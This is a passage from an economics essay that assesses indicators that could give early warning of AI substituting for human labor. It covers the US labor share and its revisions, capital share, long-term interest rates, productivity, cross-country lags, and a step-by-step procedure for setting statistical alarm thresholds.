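The lab held the trend flat so that persistent trends would count as evidence, which makes sense if the automation of the 2000s was an early stage of the same process. It also wanted a falling indicator to recover before it counted as a signal. Extending the old trend would not require a recovery, because a share that had fallen for years and then leveled off would soon be far above its projected path and rate as strong. An analyst who wants to know whether AI changed something can run both versions and count a signal only when the indicator is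 above both its 2010 level and its extended trend.

### The labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, puts the labor share of US nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A series that has been falling for decades sets records often, so "lowest ever" is not a threshold. It had been the headline all year:

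| Published in 2026 | Quarter | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | January–March | 54.1% |
| June 4 | January–March | 53.7% |
| August | April–June | 52.9% |
| September 3 | April–June | 52.8% |
| November 5 | July–September | 53.0% |

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, reported the 54.1%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had revised down by 0.4 points by June. If 53.0% is the lowest on record, the labor share fell or held level between the last two rows, even though they seem to show a rise, because the Bureau must have revised its second-quarter figure up to at least 53.0%. Comparing quarters only within a single release avoids this problem. The Bureau is due to publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8.

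Revisions and new data can also change the conclusion drawn from wages. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had risen by 2.2% over a year while real hourly pay had fallen by 0.1%, which matches the pattern for a near-full substitute in the table of predictions. In November, after a revision and another quarter of data, it reported that productivity had risen by 2.1% and real pay by 1.0%, which matches the pattern for a partial substitute.

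In November's figures, pay growth was 1.1 points below productivity growth. If consumer and business prices rose equally, that gap would lower a labor share of 53.6% by 0.6 points in a year, to 53.0%. That is close to the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus measured after 2000. At his rate, capital's share would rise from 47% to 80% in about 70 years, so his date of around 2100 has hardly changed.

Trade, aging and other causes explain the long decline in labor's share at least as well as AI does, and GDN Online, a news site, also lists weaker unions. Changes in profits can move the share quickly. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but they had risen at least as fast in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

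The labor share is still the best single candidate for an early warning, because its direction shows whether AI complements or substitutes for labor by one of the two tests, and because it should move early. In Korinek and Suh's model, it falls well before the wage peaks. A transformation would also stand out from the old trend. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows by 15% a year and the labor share drops from 60% to 45%. That drop averages 3.75 percentage points a year, eight times the trend since 2000.

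The labor share is harder to use across countries. Many countries publish it only once a year, and they treat the income of the self-employed differently. Profits can also move without any change in work. Ireland's measured GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there, and its labor share fell as a result. AI income that companies book abroad distorts the share in the same way.

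### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the share of a good's price that becomes income to capital, counting every supplier. Suppose a phone sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as capital income and spends $50 on parts. The parts makers pay $30 of that in wages and keep $20 as capital income. Capital receives $50 in all, so the network-adjusted share is 50%. The manufacturer alone appears more automated, because capital receives $30 of the $50 in value that the manufacturer adds, or 60%.

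If the capital share in electronics reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no human work anywhere in the chain, which is how Nordhaus's runaway growth happens. A rise in that share would therefore be a more specific warning than a rise in the overall capital share. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the share in electronics as flat or slightly falling, and the highest capital share in any industry as below its peak earlier in the century. So the strong signal from the overall capital share doesn't seem to come from the industry that makes AI hardware.

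The measure can mislead too. If a chip company doubles its profit margin, the share rises even though no machine has replaced anyone. Calculating the share also requires input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and take a long time to compile. Such tables exist for dozens of countries, but Reshef and Santoni's 2019 study of 40 countries had data only to 2014. A five-year lag is too long for an early warning, though the data can still be used to test a theory.

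### Long-term interest rates

Bond prices change daily and depend on what investors expect, so they could give a warning before the change itself. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think they may not survive. In the simplest version of the theory,

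real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. If expected growth stayed at 2%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%.

Whether interest rates give an early warning depends on the maturity of the bond. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in 20 years, the 10-year rate would stay at 3%, while the 30-year rate would be 5.7%, the average of 20 years at 3% and ten at 11%. Stanford's tracker uses the 10-year rate, so it would miss the expected jump. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.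 Low rates therefore can't reassure anyone who already doubts the market's forecast.

The theory is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reprints the abstract of a paper that models investors who differ from one another. When AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% in that model, the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. An analyst who watched only government bonds would conclude that AGI was not coming. An older post on the blog, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI brought new products, such as treatments that added healthy years, people might want to save more to afford them.

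The evidence so far also runs against the simple theory. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, describes a study by Andrews and Farboodi that found Treasury yields fell around 17 releases of major AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the result a puzzle, because both abundance and extinction should raise yields. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts when they saw the models, but the essay suggests this may not be the only explanation. For example, faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, which would make US government debt safer and lower the yield investors demand.

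Even if economists agreed on which way AI moves interest rates, a high rate would not show whether AI complements or substitutes for labor, since rates rise in all three columns of the table of predictions. A high rate is best treated as a weak sign that investors expect something large, because central banks and government borrowing also move rates.

### Productivity, equipment and electricity

US labor productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019. This is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947, so whether growth has accelerated depends on the baseline. Productivity figures are published about five weeks after the quarter ends, but they are noisy. The Bureau raised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1% between its September and November releases. That 0.7-point revision to one quarter's annualized rate is larger than the half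 point or less that AI adds to yearly GDP growth by 2030 in the modest scenario.

Overestimating output can also create a false sign of automation, because it lowers the measured labor share and raises measured productivity growth at the same time. If statisticians overestimate output by 1%, a true labor share of 53.5% appears as 53.0%, and productivity growth that year looks about one percentage point too high.

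Stanford's lab treats information equipment's share of business equipment as a mild signal, but it measures the equipment at current cost, so a rise in prices looks like a rise in quantity. If information equipment is worth $20 of every $100 of business equipment and its price rises by 10%, its share rises to 22/102, or 21.6%, with no increase in quantity. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data center inputs have become more expensive, by enough to raise overall inflation. The share also fell between 2000 and 2015 and has only returned to its level of the early 2000s.

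The Federal Reserve (2026) uses South Korean semiconductor export prices as a guide to the cost of building AI, because Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM memory. These prices are a fast measure of demand for AI hardware, but they contain no information about workers.

Electricity generation has similar limits. Many countries publish figures within months, and a largely automated economy would be hard to run without more power. But electric cars and hot summers also raise demand, and more efficient chips lower it. Nordhaus notes that the energy needed for a calculation fell roughly ten-trillionfold between ENIAC, an early computer, and a modern desktop. Like AI investment, generation rises where the data centers are rather than where workers use AI.

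| Indicator | Speed in the US | Separates complement from substitute? | Use across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | five weeks after the quarter | yes, by the labor-share test | often yearly; definitions differ |
| Network-adjusted capital share | a year or more | yes, by the same test | several years late |
| Long-term real interest rate | daily | no | mostly common to all countries |
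| Productivity growth | five weeks after the quarter | no | good |
| Electricity generation | months | no | good, but follows data centers |

### Which countries would change first

Rich countries would probably show a change first. The blog ChatGDP gives four reasons. More of their output comes from office work, which AI can do sooner than physical work. They can borrow more cheaply to buy machines, they have reliable power and internet, and their wages are high. In the blog's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle with it would save the employer $15,000, while replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, would lose the employer $48,000.

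The blog turns this into a lag:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(how much worse the country's ratio of machine costs to wages is)

If costs halve every three years, a country with a ratio ten times worse is about ten years behind. The ratio in Lilongwe is 32.5 times worse than in Seattle, which gives a lag of 15 years. ChatGDP uses ten years as its main assumption, partly because poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones but have taken longer to use new technology intensively. The lag may not be fixed. Commenting on a draft, Rasmus Andersen pointed out that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions.

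During the lag, slower countries are a useful comparison group, because a shock that hit everyone would show up in their labor shares too. Their interest rates are a poor comparison, because capital moves. When investors can lend anywhere,

national real rate = world real rate + expected real fall in the currency + risk premium

If AI raises returns in the United States, money flows there until borrowers elsewhere must also pay more. ChatGDP predicts that capital will flow from poor countries to rich ones and push up interest rates in the poor ones. Suppose AI use rises by 30 points in a rich country and its real interest rate rises by 2 points. In a poor country, AI use rises by 5 points and the rate rises by 3 points because capital is leaving. A regression across the two countries would make each point of AI use appear to lower the rate by 0.04 points, although AI raised both rates.

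Capital flows therefore remove most of the cross-country signal from interest rates. A world average of long-term rates keeps whatever signal there is. To compare countries, an analyst could look at the flows themselves, since a country where investors expect unusually high returns should attract more foreign capital. Data on these flows need the same caution about tax havens as Ireland's GDP.

Which countries change first is more informative than how many change. With 30 countries and a 5% threshold, one or two will give a false alarm at any time, and a world recession could set off many together. Suppose labor shares fall below their thresholds in five of the 30. If AI played no part, the chance that all five would be among the ten heaviest users of AI is 0.2%, and the chance that at least four would be is 3%. A recession that hit every country equally would be unlikely to produce that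 pattern, but one that hit rich countries harder could, so the analyst would still have to rule out income and the mix of jobs as explanations.

### Setting up a warning

The following procedure uses the US labor share as its example, and the margins of error are invented.

1. Name the event. "AI becomes a substitute" could mean a falling labor share or falling pay, and these need different indicators. For pay, use total labor income per working-age person.
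2. Choose few indicators. Four are enough: the labor share, total labor income per working-age person, productivity growth and the 30-year real interest rate. The labor share and labor income can show the direction of AI's effect, while the other two indicate its scale.
3. Fix the number of checks. Four indicators checked once a year from 2027 to 2030 make 16 tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, each test gets 5%/16, or 0.3%. This works even if the indicators move together. It corresponds to 2.73 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.645.
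4. Convert that into points. Suppose the labor share normally misses its trend forecast by 0.7 points, and first estimates are wrong by another 0.4. The combined error is √(0.7² + 0.4²), or 0.8 points, so the threshold is 2.2 points below the extended trend. The margin should widen for forecasts further ahead. The share must also be below its 2010 level.
5. Check what the threshold can detect. If the fall in the extreme scenario were spread evenly, the labor share would be 2.2 points below trend after about eight months. If AI only doubled the old rate of decline, the gap would be 1.9 points after four years, and the alarm would probably stay silent. A lower threshold would catch the slower change but raise more false alarms, and the choice depends on which mistake costs more.
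6. Confirm before acting. Wait for a revised release, compare quarters from that release alone, and check whether the countries that use the most AI crossed their thresholds first.
7. Write down in advance what each reading would change, as in the table below, and publish the readings that show nothing along with the others.

| Labor share | Labor income per working-age person | Likely meaning | What it would change |
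|---|---|---|---|
| on trend | rising | no turn | keep using estimates from earlier data |
| below threshold | rising | substitute by the labor-share test, probably not by the wage test | stop assuming that workers gain in proportion to output; review how far taxes depend on wages |
| below threshold | falling | probably a substitute by both tests | stop extrapolating from earlier data; prepare income support that doesn't depend on finding a new job |
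| on trend | falling | probably a recession | use ordinary recession policy; draw no conclusion about AI |
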